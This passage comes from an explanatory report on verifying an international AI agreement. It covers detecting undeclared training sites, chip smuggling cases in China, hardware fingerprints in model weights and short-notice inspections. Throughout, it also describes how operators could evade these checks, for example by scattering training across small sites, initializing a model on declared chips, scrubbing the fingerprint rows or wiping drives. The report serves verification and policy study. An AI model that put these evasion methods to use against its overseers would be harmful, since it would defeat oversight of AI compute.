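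Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent economists who compared China's electricity use with its official growth figures and suggested that the growth was exaggerated. That discrepancy was across an entire economy, so it is little evidence that the same method could find one building. Wasil and colleagues expect coarse measurements to reveal only large violations. Grid records also omit power that a site generates for itself, although in an open country that generation may leave other evidence, such as the turbine permits for Meta's site in Ohio.

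### Customs data and payments

Customs officials record what crosses a border, so analysts could look for a region that imports far more AI chips than its declared data centers need. Wasil and colleagues compare this to Blue Lantern, a US State Department program that checks the buyers of American defense equipment before and after shipment and has uncovered violations of export law. But customs data don't cover chips that a country makes for itself.

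Banks could flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury. In the early 2010s, one such report led investigators to an international bribery scheme and resulted in several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million. At 2025 prices, 32,500 H100s would cost about $1 billion, and a purchase that large would stand out if an analyst could connect the payments. But the chips for a 1 MW site would probably cost tens of millions of dollars, a common price for factory equipment. A government that buys from a domestic supplier through a domestic bank may also leave no record that a foreign analyst can obtain.

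Procurement records have revealed some of China's trade in restricted chips. The United States has restricted exports of NVIDIA's best AI chips to China since 2022, but buying or selling them in China is not illegal. Reuters' *China's military and government acquire Nvidia chips despite US ban* reported in January 2024 that state bodies had published more than 100 tenders for one restricted model alone. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes tenders in which even military agencies sought NVIDIA hardware between 2019 and 2025.

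### Blackwell racks in Shanghai

On November 27, 2026, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data center called the Yangtze River Delta Project. One of them had pledged hardware as collateral for a bank loan of 96 million yuan (about $13 million), and documents filed with Chinese regulators that month contained a serial number. Reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and found a product from the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. Its model name matched a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Shipping these chips to China without a US license has always been illegal.

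The other company had described a server with Blackwell chips in loan papers from late 2025. It also disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips, an improved version of the H100, but gave no serial numbers for them.

Customs records also show that in May 2025 the second company received an $11 million shipment, flown from Malaysia to Shanghai and labeled "storage chassis". The product code was for computing servers, and the price of $264,108 per unit was too high for a storage chassis but plausible for a server with H100-generation chips. At that price, the shipment contained about 42 units, which would need only about half a megawatt if they were eight-chip servers. Customs data can therefore sometimes reveal equipment for a site too small to stand out in a satellite image.

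Bloomberg could not establish how the GB300 rack reached China. Gigabyte declined to say who it had sold the rack to, citing company policy. Inspectors under an AI agreement could trace a rack like this more easily if the chip ledger gave them a right to the seller's record of the buyer.

The papers also covered only hardware that companies had offered as collateral, so the total at the site is unknown. Local media said the site was designed for up to 800,000 servers. Its construction plans specify more processing power for the available electricity than Chinese chips could easily provide. This suggests the operators intended to use many more NVIDIA chips, but it doesn't show that they obtained them.

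Local media had already written about the data center, and Bloomberg was investigating companies connected with it. The case is therefore closer to finding undeclared chips at a known site than to finding an undeclared site.

### Reuters' review of Chinese documents

Two weeks earlier, Baptista's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects* described a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures. The review identified projects and equipment deals involving restricted NVIDIA chips, with a combined value of more than 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion). That total includes planned projects as well as finished ones, and the cost of buildings and power systems as well as chips, so it does not show how many chips are in use.

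Five of the main projects detailed in Baptista's *Factbox-China's $3 billion-plus pipeline of Nvidia-powered AI data centres* are still planned or under construction. They account for 14.1 billion yuan, about 60% of the total, and Baptista reports no confirmed chip deliveries to any of them. The largest, in Fujian province, was still looking for commercial partners.

One of the five, in Gansu province, shows what documents can add to satellite images. Its developers planned to install about 3,072 H100s and H200s in a converted commercial site that would need roughly 4.5 MW. Satellite analysts looking for newly cleared land or a new roof could easily have overlooked it. The tender documents gave the number and type of chips but do not establish whether any arrived.

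Some projects were already running. Wuxi's city government had announced in March 2025 that a cluster of H800s was in operation. NVIDIA designed the H800 for the Chinese market and could legally sell it there until October 2023, so the cluster alone is not evidence of smuggling. Baptista notes that the findings do not establish how the restricted chips reached their users.

Plans can also greatly exaggerate how many chips a country has. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025) summarizes an earlier Bloomberg investigation of data centers in China's western deserts. Investment approvals, tenders and company filings implied that developers hoped to install about 115,000 restricted chips. US officials estimated that all of China had only about 25,000, and people familiar with the black market doubted that any network could smuggle 100,000.

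The table compares the date of the earliest record with the date of the news report. It includes a small purchase reported in Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*.

| Hardware | Earliest dated record | News report | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment to Shanghai, possibly servers of the H100's generation | May 2025 | November 27, 2026 | 18 months | Bloomberg |
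| Server with Blackwell chips, Shanghai | Late 2025 | November 27, 2026 | About a year | Bloomberg |
| GB300 rack, Shanghai | November 2026 | November 27, 2026 | Under a month | Bloomberg |
| H800 cluster, Wuxi | March 2025 | November 13, 2026 | 20 months | Baptista |
| Two H200 chips, Northwestern Polytechnical University | October 21, 2026 | November 11, 2026 | 3 weeks | Reuters |

Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters gives installation dates, so these gaps only roughly indicate how long the hardware had been in place. The Wuxi cluster was already running when the city announced it, and the GB300 rack may have been in Shanghai for months before the filing. In three of the five cases, the gap was much longer than the 90 days the secret run would take. Investigators working full time for an inspectorate might be faster than journalists, but they would still have to wait for someone to file the paperwork.

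The university's purchase of two chips shows that a document search can find purchases of any size if the buyer is willing to leave a record. These buyers were getting around American rules and had little reason to hide from their own government, which often required the records. A state running a secret program would have no reason to publish a tender or register its chips as collateral, so these cases don't show how likely outsiders are to detect such a program. They are more relevant to a first declaration, which inspectors could compare with papers that companies filed before anyone had a reason to hide the chips.

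### Insiders and intelligence services

A small site needs fewer builders and technicians than a large one. But the researchers who design and train an advanced model do much the same work wherever the chips are, so dozens of people may still know about a secret run on a few racks. Any of them could tell a foreign government or an inspector.

Wasil and colleagues cite the whistleblower program of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, as a precedent. It pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people received $83 million for revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement.

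Under that program, the government protects employees from their employers. An engineer who exposed a state's secret data center would be in a position more like that of Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli technician who gave a British newspaper photographs of his country's nuclear weapons plant in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. His evidence was detailed, but Israel had probably had nuclear weapons for almost two decades when he revealed it.

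Because a state might stop its employees from contacting inspectors, Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview them in person. This would help inspectors reach the staff of declared companies and laboratories, some of whom might know about a secret project elsewhere. But inspectors could not arrange to interview people whose existence the state had concealed.

Intelligence services can combine satellite images and financial records with intercepted messages, hacked networks and human sources. Baker and colleagues treat this work as one of six layers of verification, and note that a state may be able to do it without anyone's permission. They say its effectiveness is unclear and that third parties would find the results harder to verify. A government that protects its sources can't show others the evidence behind an accusation.

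The record of detecting secret nuclear sites is mixed. In September 2009, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, before the plant had started to operate. The following year, North Korea showed visiting American scientists about 2,000 centrifuges in a building at Yongbyon, its best-known nuclear complex, which outsiders had not publicly identified as an enrichment plant. The North Korean case is more worrying for an AI agreement because centrifuges, like AI chips, fit in an ordinary industrial building, and a few thousand of them need little power. Intelligence services can also wrongly conclude that a country is hiding something, as they did about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

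Estimates of AI chip numbers vary too widely to show whether a country has enough hidden hardware for a large run. The American officials' figure of 25,000 restricted chips in China is slightly below what the secret run needs. The draft treaty discussed earlier gives an estimate of 100,000 to a million smuggled H100s, which would be enough for 3 to 30 such runs. Sales figures also conflict. In August 2026, NVIDIA said it was effectively excluded from China's data center market, while the research firm IDC estimated that NVIDIA still accounted for 34% of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of the year. Baptista cautions that the two figures measure different things.

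### Would a large hidden site be found?

Physical signs, such as the chillers that Epoch AI counts and the heat that Wasil and colleagues describe, support the view that inspectors would find large violations. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes a stronger claim, that an unapproved training run would be about as hard to hide as a plane taking off in view of air-traffic control. But the inspectors it describes would work alongside the staff of AI laboratories and data centers, with access to their hardware and research, so the claim assumes that inspectors already know about the site.

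Others give remote detection a smaller role. Baker and colleagues list satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to their six layers of verification. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. Wasil and colleagues are interested in infrared images, but warn that a state could disguise a large data center as another energy-intensive facility or divide the computing among smaller sites.

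Much of this disagreement is about the size of site that inspectors need to find. Foreign analysts would probably notice a new 200 MW complex during construction, because it is big and takes a long time to build. Nobody has shown that analysts could find a 1 MW room by its heat or power use, and there are good physical reasons to doubt it. An agreement that only bans training runs far above 10^26 FLOP could therefore rely on satellites much more than one with a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

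Analysts who notice a large building must also show that it contains undeclared AI chips. A declaration would help, because they could remove every declared data center from their list of large buildings with heavy cooling and ask the state to explain the rest. Wasil and colleagues suggest that states could also promise not to interfere with one another's satellites, and exchange data, as the United States and Russia did under their nuclear arms treaties.

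### Training spread over many sites

Satellite analysts would find a training run much harder to detect if it were spread across small sites instead of large ones. The 45 MW run could occupy 45 sites of 1 MW, each with about 700 H100s. With Rubin chips running in 8-bit, five sites would be enough. Each site would resemble the hospitals and offices that already produce false leads.

The sites would still have to keep exchanging corrections to the model's weights, which could produce unusual network traffic. For the earlier example of a model with 100 billion weights, sending all 200 gigabytes of corrections every ten seconds would take a connection of 160 gigabits per second. Few offices or hospitals use nearly that much. However, researchers have developed training methods in which the sites exchange corrections much less often. These methods usually make training somewhat less efficient,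 but they also make the traffic less distinctive. An outside analyst would also need access to the network, and encryption would normally hide everything except the volume and timing of the data.

A dispersed run needs more buildings, power connections, deliveries and technicians than a run at a single site, and any of these could expose it. If investigators found one site, they might find others through its suppliers or staff. But they might not recognize the site as part of a large run, because a room with 700 H100s is far below the "large-scale" computing that Baker and colleagues set out to verify, and many universities and companies could have one for ordinary reasons. Investigators would have to show that one party controlled several such rooms and was using them for the same run.

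## Does computing leave traces that inspectors could sample, as nuclear work does?

Computers leave very little behind for inspectors to sample. Nuclear inspectors use environmental sampling, in which they wipe surfaces or collect soil, water or air, and laboratories search the samples for traces of a controlled activity. Inspectors have sometimes worked out from the dust in an emptied building what went on there. An AI agreement would benefit greatly from an equivalent, because an owner could remove a cluster before inspectors arrived. For example, a room of 700 H100s holds about 88 servers, which weigh 11 metric tons in total and would fit on one large truck.

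### From the swab to the isotope ratio

Processing uranium almost inevitably releases particles around a thousandth of a millimeter across, which settle in cracks and ventilation ducts and travel on shoes. A particle that size weighs a few trillionths of a gram but contains about 13 billion uranium atoms, enough for a laboratory to analyze.

The IAEA assembles its sampling kits in a clean room so that the cloths carry no uranium to the site. There, one inspector puts on fresh gloves and wipes a surface with a cotton cloth 10 centimeters square. A second inspector handles the bags and paperwork, so that only one person touches the cloth. They seal the cloth in two bags and number it. They usually take several samples from the same place so that the agency has spares if the state disputes the result.

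The sealed bags go to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Staff there screen the cloths for radioactivity, replace the site's name with a code, and send them to laboratories in several countries. The analysts don't know whose dust they are examining, and no single government controls the result. The process often takes months.

Measuring particles one at a time often reveals more than dissolving the cloth and measuring all its uranium together. In one method, the analyst transfers the dust to a small disc and sweeps a beam of charged atoms across it. The beam knocks atoms out of each particle, and a mass spectrometer sorts them by weight. This gives the particle's ratio of isotopes, which are forms of the same element that differ in mass. Suppose a cloth holds 1,000 particles of natural uranium and one particle of the same size enriched to 60% uranium-235. Together they average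 0.78% uranium-235, barely above the natural level of about 0.72%, but measuring each particle separately clearly shows the enriched one.

The ratios also narrow down what the uranium was for. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3–5% uranium-235, while weapons material contains about 90%. Uranium-236 barely exists in nature but forms inside reactors, so a particle with much of it comes from uranium that has been in a reactor. Plutonium decays at a known rate, which lets analysts estimate when someone last purified it, as they did with North Korea's in 1992.

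### Three buildings and their owners' explanations

In early 2003, Iran told the IAEA that the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran had made centrifuge parts but had never tested centrifuges with uranium. Iran refused to let inspectors take samples until August, and by then workers had extensively renovated the building. The samples still contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas between 1998 and 2002.

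Iran attributed the highly enriched particles to secondhand parts it had bought abroad. In 2005 Pakistan, where the parts came from, let the IAEA examine centrifuge components, and the results on balance supported Iran's explanation for most of the particles. The swabs had exposed a false declaration, but they did not prove that Iran had made highly enriched uranium.

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in the Syrian desert. Syria cleared away the ruins and put up a new building on the spot, but inspectors who came in June 2008 still found particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said that the old building had been military, not nuclear, and that the uranium came from Israeli missiles. The IAEA thought the missiles were an unlikely source because the particles' isotopes, chemistry and shape did not fit uranium munitions.

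The particles showed that processed uranium had been present, but they didn't prove that the building was a reactor. The IAEA concluded in May 2011 that it very likely was one, but only by combining the samples with other evidence, including images of the building before and after the attack. Syria refused further visits to the site for years. In 2025, the IAEA reported that samples taken from a related location 17 years after the attack also contained processed uranium. Syria's new government said it had no information that could explain the uranium.

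Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly accused Iran in September 2018 of keeping nuclear material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, on the edge of Tehran. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019, after Iran had removed the containers stored at the site, and found particles of processed natural uranium. The IAEA said Iran's later explanations were not technically credible. In May 2025, it concluded that Iran had stored nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both at the site from 2009 to 2018, but it does not know where these items are now.

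At each of these places, a government or an exile group had already named the building as suspect. Sampling confirmed the suspicion, even after the owners had spent months removing evidence.

### Comparing a chip with a uranium particle

Inspectors can detect past nuclear work by sampling because enriched uranium is absent from ordinary dust and has distinctive isotope ratios. It also persists, since uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, and it is hard to remove. Renovations in Iran failed to eliminate it.

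Other arms inspections rely on similar physical signals. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but permitted the SS-25, which had the same first stage. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. Baker notes that the test-ban network listens for the sound waves of an explosion and samples the air for particles. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, a station thousands of kilometers away in Canada detected radioactive xenon.

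Running a chip releases no rare substance. Silicon makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust, and every building has copper in it. Liquid-cooled servers commonly use water mixed with glycol, which is also used in antifreeze. Chips contain small amounts of less common metals, but so do phones, and the metals stay inside the package. Computing doesn't change one element into another. A swab from the floor of an emptied data center would therefore pick up much the same dust as one from an office floor.

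A running cluster draws power and gives off heat, noise and radio emissions. Some of these signals are distinctive at close range. Kimpson, for example, distinguished training from ordinary use with a coil around a cable. But the current, noise and radio emissions stop when the operator turns off the power, and the leftover heat fades within hours or days. Inspectors therefore have to be measuring at the time to detect the "measurable footprint" that Help Net Security correctly says computing resources leave.

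Computing leaves a faint physical trace in the chips themselves, because transistors slow down slightly with use. Engineers have used this effect to catch dealers who sell old chips as new. Inspectors might apply such a test to chips that a state claims to have kept in storage. They would need physical access to the chips, though, and the owner of a secret cluster would remove those first.

Negotiators could try to make computing detectable by requiring a rare marker in chips or their coolant. A 1991 convention requires manufacturers to add a chemical marker to plastic explosives so that detectors can find them. But chips, unlike explosives, don't give off vapor that detectors could pick up, and a marker in the coolant would catch only operators who bought marked coolant.

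### Records left in drives and networks

Computers leave most of their lasting traces as data. A training program regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model so that a fault doesn't destroy months of work. For a model with 100 billion weights, one copy can take up more than a terabyte, because it also includes the running averages that the program uses to adjust the weights. The operator's drives may also hold the training data and a log of errors.

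Many drives also record how many hours they have run and how much data has been written to them. If a company says it has kept its servers in crates since delivery, but their drives have each run for 2,160 hours, the servers have probably been working for 90 days. In early 2025, the German technology outlet Heise investigated used Seagate hard disks that dealers had sold as new. The dealers had reset the standard counter, but a second, less familiar log showed that some disks had run for up to 50,000 hours.

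A state that prepares for an inspection can do better than those dealers. It can encrypt every drive from the start and later delete the key, which makes the data unreadable in seconds, or it can shred the drives and install new ones. Iran had no such option at Kalaye. Missing drives are suspicious, but companies routinely destroy old ones to protect customers' data, so an inspector could conclude little from their absence.

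The operator has less control over data that has left the building. Network providers may keep records of how much traffic passed between two addresses and when. Machines can also be visible to outsiders. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* mentions an earlier case in which B300s, a type of Blackwell chip, were found exposed on China Telecom's network. A careful operator would avoid this by keeping a secret cluster offline.

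### Starting values that survive training

A trained model is the only product of training that its owner is sure to keep, and it can contain traces of the hardware used. On November 12, 2026, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue published evidence of this in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which examined models whose weights anyone can download. Six of them, released since April 2026 by the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, contain traces that match Blackwell chips. Exporting those chips to China requires a US government license, and nobody has reported that one was granted.

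His method depends on initialization, the first step of training, in which software fills the model with random-looking numbers. The numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from a given starting number, or seed. PyTorch, the most common training software, splits this work among thousands of threads that run in parallel on the chip, and the number of threads depends on how many processing units the chip has.

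Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, retells DePue's simplified example. With 48 workers, one worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97 in the model. With 40 workers, the same numbers land in positions 1, 41 and 81. The arrangement therefore gives away the number of workers. On real chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, PyTorch uses 2,048 threads per processing unit for large sets of weights. That gives these totals:

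| Chip | Processing units | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper generation, including the H100 | 132 | 270,336 |
| Blackwell B200 or B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| Blackwell GB200 or GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

Training then overwrites most of the starting values, but some weights belong to words or symbols that never appear in the training data, so the data give no basis for adjusting them. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for ones that would reproduce these leftover values. With so many attempts, some will match by luck. He calculated that the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary random variation, while the strongest evidence for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385.

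DePue also tested the result on real chips. An H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values in the 2024 model DeepSeek-V3, according to the Russian outlet iXBT's *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). For the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, he selected 469 rows of weights. A B300 reproduced 445 of them exactly and another 16 closely. Training had partly altered the other 8. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's values, and changing the seed by one destroyed the match. A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows he tested in Moonshot's Kimi K3.

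### How strong is the evidence from the weights?

DePue checked the method on 24 models whose developers had said what hardware they used, and it agreed with them every time. That is encouraging, although a method that was wrong for one model in eight would still get 24 right in a row about 4% of the time. Because these developers had named their chips openly, the test also can't show how well the method would work against someone trying to disguise them. More test cases may be hard to find. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform and found that few developers name their training hardware.

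The physical match for V4-Flash is harder to explain away than the count of 24. The main alternative is the MI300X, a chip from NVIDIA's competitor AMD. It normally has 304 active processing units, but DePue reproduced the Blackwell arrangement on one by switching off all but 148 or 152. NVIDIA and AMD chips round some calculations differently, and for V4-Flash this affected 377 surviving values. Of these, 363 matched the NVIDIA result and none matched the AMD result. DePue could not rule out AMD this way for the other five models, but he considers it very unlikely because the developer would have had to switch off processing units in the same unusual way.

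Outsiders have only partly checked the work. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed his results, but he does not name them. Both companies compete with the Chinese developers. Soha adds that no outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Soha describes the code as public, with data for five sets of weights, but Kasanmascheff says reviewers can get the scripts on request.

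No detailed rebuttal seems to have appeared either. The Vanguard found no comment from the four companies in the coverage it reviewed. Developers have contested such analyses before. In 2025, an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro model from an Alibaba model, because the two models' weights had similar statistical patterns. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that Huawei denied the claim and that the analysis disappeared from the site where the group had posted it. DePue's kind of evidence is stronger, because anyone with the right chip can try to reproduce exact values.

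### A type of chip, but no address or quantity

Even if DePue is right about all six models, his method identifies the type of chip that created the starting values but not where the chip was. Unemployment Labs says the findings do not establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them, or whether anyone broke export rules. The chips could have been in a rented data center abroad. Kasanmascheff notes that in July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had used GB300s in Thailand.

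The method also can't distinguish chips with the same number of processing units. The H800, made for China, leaves the same pattern as the restricted H100. The six models may also come from fewer than six training runs, since Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3 and may be a later version of it.

The weights contain no count of the chips either. DePue estimates the number by dividing the size of the training run by what one chip can do in the time available. He calculates the size from the model:

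size of run = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the weights the model uses for each token. Assuming 35% utilization and a run of two to three months, he estimates 2,000 to 3,000 chips for Kimi K3, but his full range is 1,000 to 8,000. The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, close to the 2,048 DeepSeek disclosed. For the newer models, the calculation also assumes that the chips that initialized each model also trained it. The Vanguard reports that the authors are not confident in these estimates.

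That assumption is the method's greatest weakness for inspectors. At Kalaye, the particles came from the forbidden work itself, whereas the pattern in the weights comes from initialization, which takes minutes, and the months of training afterwards do not add to it. A developer could initialize a model on declared H100s, copy the file to an undeclared facility and train it there on Blackwell chips. Inspectors who examined the trained model would find a Hopper pattern, which matches the declared H100s.

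A developer who knows about the method can also avoid leaving any pattern. It could create the starting values on an ordinary processor, or replace the unused rows before releasing the model. Replacing the rows may not remove every trace, because some other weights keep a weaker resemblance to their starting values, as Kasanmascheff notes. DeepSeek had reason to consider removing such traces before DePue published. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* cites an American official who expected the company to remove technical signs of American chips from its next model. If it tried, it missed hundreds of rows in V4-Flash. DePue found no such pattern in the later V4.1-Flash, which could mean that DeepSeek removed it or merely changed its software.

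The developer of a secret model can also keep the weights secret. All six of DePue's models were public, and their developers had no treaty to obey. Under an AI agreement, the method would be most useful for declared models, whose weights inspectors might be allowed to test without seeing the rest of the file. Suppose a state declares only Hopper chips and one of its companies releases a model with a Blackwell pattern. Inspectors could ask which chips the company had used and where they were. This kind of inconsistency justifies a question under the Additional Protocol. A developer can't recall copies of a model it has released, so in this one respect the trace is as hard to remove as uranium.

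### What each verification tool depends on

Nuclear inspectors can draw on all five kinds of evidence in the table. AI inspectors have no counterpart to the rare material, which gave nuclear inspectors their best evidence about emptied buildings. For sites that have already closed, AI inspectors would rely mostly on scarce goods, records and people. A cheater can delete logs or choose loyal staff, but it can't train a large model without chips, which are the scarce goods here. This adds to the case for the chip ledger and for inspectors at packaging plants, at least while only a few companies make the chips.

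| What the tool relies on | Nuclear, missile and test-ban inspection | Checks on AI computing | Evidence left after the machines have gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare material | Swabs, air sampling, neutron detectors | None known | Uranium particles can last for decades |
| Scarce manufactured goods | Missile counts, reports of centrifuge exports | Chip ledger, counts of memory stacks, serial-number checks, location verification | Unmatched serial numbers, but no address |
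| Energy use | Satellite images of reactor cooling | Power meters, current sensors, infrared images, counts of chillers | Only what someone measured at the time |
| Records | Plant operating logs, procurement monitoring | Job logs, customs and loan papers, drive counters, recomputation, patterns in model weights | Lasts until the owner deletes or falsifies it; copies held by others may survive |
| People | Interviews, defectors, human intelligence sources | Interviews, whistleblowers, human intelligence sources | Lasts as long as witnesses remember and are free to talk |

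## What could a short-notice visit to a suspected site establish?

Computing leaves little to sample, so inspectors at a suspected site depend on the equipment still there when they arrive. Suppose they learn of an undeclared warehouse with a 40 MW power supply. At 1.4 kW per chip, it could run about 28,600 H100s, which would complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 100 days. The same supply could run 16,000 Rubin chips, which would complete the same run in about ten days at 8-bit precision.

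Inspectors would want to know whether the suspected building is a large data center, which chips it holds and what those chips have been running. The owner would need weeks to remove the heavy electrical and cooling equipment, a few days to remove the servers, and seconds to make the data unreadable. A visit could therefore still show that the building had been a data center, even if it came too late to show what the chips ran or even which chips they were.

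No inspectorate has made a short-notice visit under an AI agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though labor-intensive. It also describes a four-level auditing scheme by Brundage and colleagues. The strictest level, which they consider not yet feasible, combines short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The two judgments are compatible because counting machines is much easier than detecting a determined deception about how they were used.

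### The request and the evidence behind it

The chemical weapons treaty has the most detailed rules for visiting a suspected site, although no state has used them. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires a request to name the country, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the suspected violation, along with the information behind the suspicion. The requesting state can withhold the exact location until shortly before the 12-hour notice goes out. An AI agreement should keep this feature because a government that doesn't know the location doesn't know which building to empty.

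The request must also specify a perimeter at least 10 meters outside any building. For the warehouse, the perimeter should enclose the substation, the cooling yard and any neighboring building that shares a power or fiber cable. Otherwise the owner could move the servers next door, where inspectors would not be allowed to enter.

Inspectors shouldn't need proof before visiting a site. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries worked through a fictional inspection. The evidence was a doctor's conversation with a chemical worker, an intercepted phone call about missing ingredients, and infrared images of unusual activity at night. Each clue had an innocent explanation, but together they justified a visit. For the warehouse, inspectors might have a grid record of the 40 MW connection,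 a satellite image of 20 or more large chillers, and unmatched serial numbers in the chip ledger for a batch of chips whose last known owner rents space there.

Inspectors could check building permits and electricity contracts before a visit without alerting the owner. Asking for an explanation first, as the Additional Protocol normally requires, would reveal that a visit was coming.

### What disappears during the notice period

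The 28,600 H100s would fill about 3,575 servers in 900 racks. Nobody seems to have published figures on how fast a crew could remove them, but xAI said that training at Colossus began 19 days after the first rack arrived. If all 100,000 chips were installed by then, a crew working at the same pace would fill the warehouse in five or six days. Removal should be quicker because it requires no testing.

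As a rough estimate, suppose 20 crews each take 15 minutes to remove and load a server. They would remove 80 servers an hour and finish in about 45 hours, with about 40 large truckloads. The Rubin chips would take up only 222 racks, which the crews could wheel out whole.

Large transformers are much harder to move because they weigh tens of tons and need cranes and special trucks. They are also hard to replace, which discourages an owner from scrapping them to hide a site. In 2025, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at about 128 weeks. Large chillers often take many months to arrive. The suppliers would therefore have orders from long before the visit, naming a buyer and a delivery address. An owner can avoid some of these obstacles by renting generators and portable coolers. xAI relied partly on mobile gas generators in Colossus's early months,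 and an owner could drive such equipment away within days.

The table applies these estimates to an owner who starts clearing the warehouse as soon as notice arrives.

| Evidence | After 2 hours | After 24 hours | After several days | After 24 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substation, transformers, fixed cooling plant | All there | All there | All there, perhaps switched off | Mostly there; rented equipment gone |
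| Racks, heavy power cables, fiber links | All there | Nearly all there | Some gone, or reused for ordinary servers | Possibly all gone, leaving marks on floors and walls |
| AI chips | Over 95% there | Just under half there | None | None |
| Readable data on the owner's drives | Possibly none | Possibly none | Possibly none | Possibly none |
| Records and memories outside the owner's control | Intact | Intact | Intact, though staff may have agreed on a story | Intact, though some staff may have moved away |

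Inspectors could therefore establish which chips the warehouse holds if they gave two hours' notice, but not if they gave several days. After 24 days, the building might already be a working factory. The owner of the Rubin chips could also start a 10^26 FLOP run when notice arrived and finish it two weeks before the inspectors came in.

Removing chips in a hurry would leave evidence. If the warehouse had drawn a steady 38 MW for months and the load fell to 2 MW an hour after notice, the owner would have to explain why. Inspectors should therefore get the grid operator to preserve its meter readings before they tell the state where they are going. They could also arrange for a satellite to photograph the loading docks during the notice period.

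### Watching the exits

Under the chemical rules, the host has up to 12 hours after the inspectors land to start recording vehicles leaving the site. The notice period adds another 12 hours, so trucks could leave unrecorded for a full day. On the estimate above, that is long enough to remove more than half the servers.

Inspectors may take over the exit records when they reach the perimeter, and may look inside departing vehicles within limits that protect secrets. They may not search people or private cars leaving the site. That exemption is reasonable for a chemical plant, where the evidence may be tons of material, but drafters of an AI agreement could not copy it, because AI chips are small enough to carry.

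Getting a whole team to the site quickly would also be difficult. The fictional inspection Tucker describes needed 30 inspectors, though most real exercises had used teams of about ten. The two airlines that flew to the country had only ten free seats a day each, so the full team would have needed two days to get there. An AI inspectorate could keep a few people in each region who can reach a site within hours, seal the exits and wait for the others.

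The host may dispute the perimeter for up to three days after taking the team to the site. During that time, inspectors can use instruments from a 50-meter-wide strip around the outside. Scher and colleagues think measurements of power draw, heat and network traffic from a data center's perimeter can give some clues about what is happening inside. At the warehouse, a thermal camera pointed at the chillers could show whether they were removing roughly 40 MW of heat.

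### Entry and the order of work

At most sites that a state has declared, the chemical treaty limits briefing and planning to three hours once inspectors reach the perimeter. At an undeclared site, the host has the full 108 hours. The treaty therefore allows the longest delay where the host is most likely to be hiding something. An agreement on chips would need to allow the shortest delay at undeclared sites.

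Iraq agreed to a useful compromise in the 1990s. According to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry, the chief inspector and an Iraqi escort could enter as soon as Iraq declared a site sensitive. They would make sure nobody moved anything or burned documents while the two sides arranged the full inspection. At the warehouse, one inspector could stand in the hall with a camera while the host covered the screens. This would keep the servers in place but would not stop someone from deleting data remotely. Inspectors could prevent that by disconnecting the site from the network, but this would cut off service to customers if the site really does have any.

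A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention lasts at most 84 consecutive hours unless the host agrees to extend it. Under the same limit, inspectors at the warehouse should start with the evidence that is easiest to remove. They would photograph every row of racks, open servers at random, and compare the chips' serial numbers with the ledger. They would then seal the drives and trace the network cables. They could leave the transformers and cooling pipes, which are harder to remove, until the last day.

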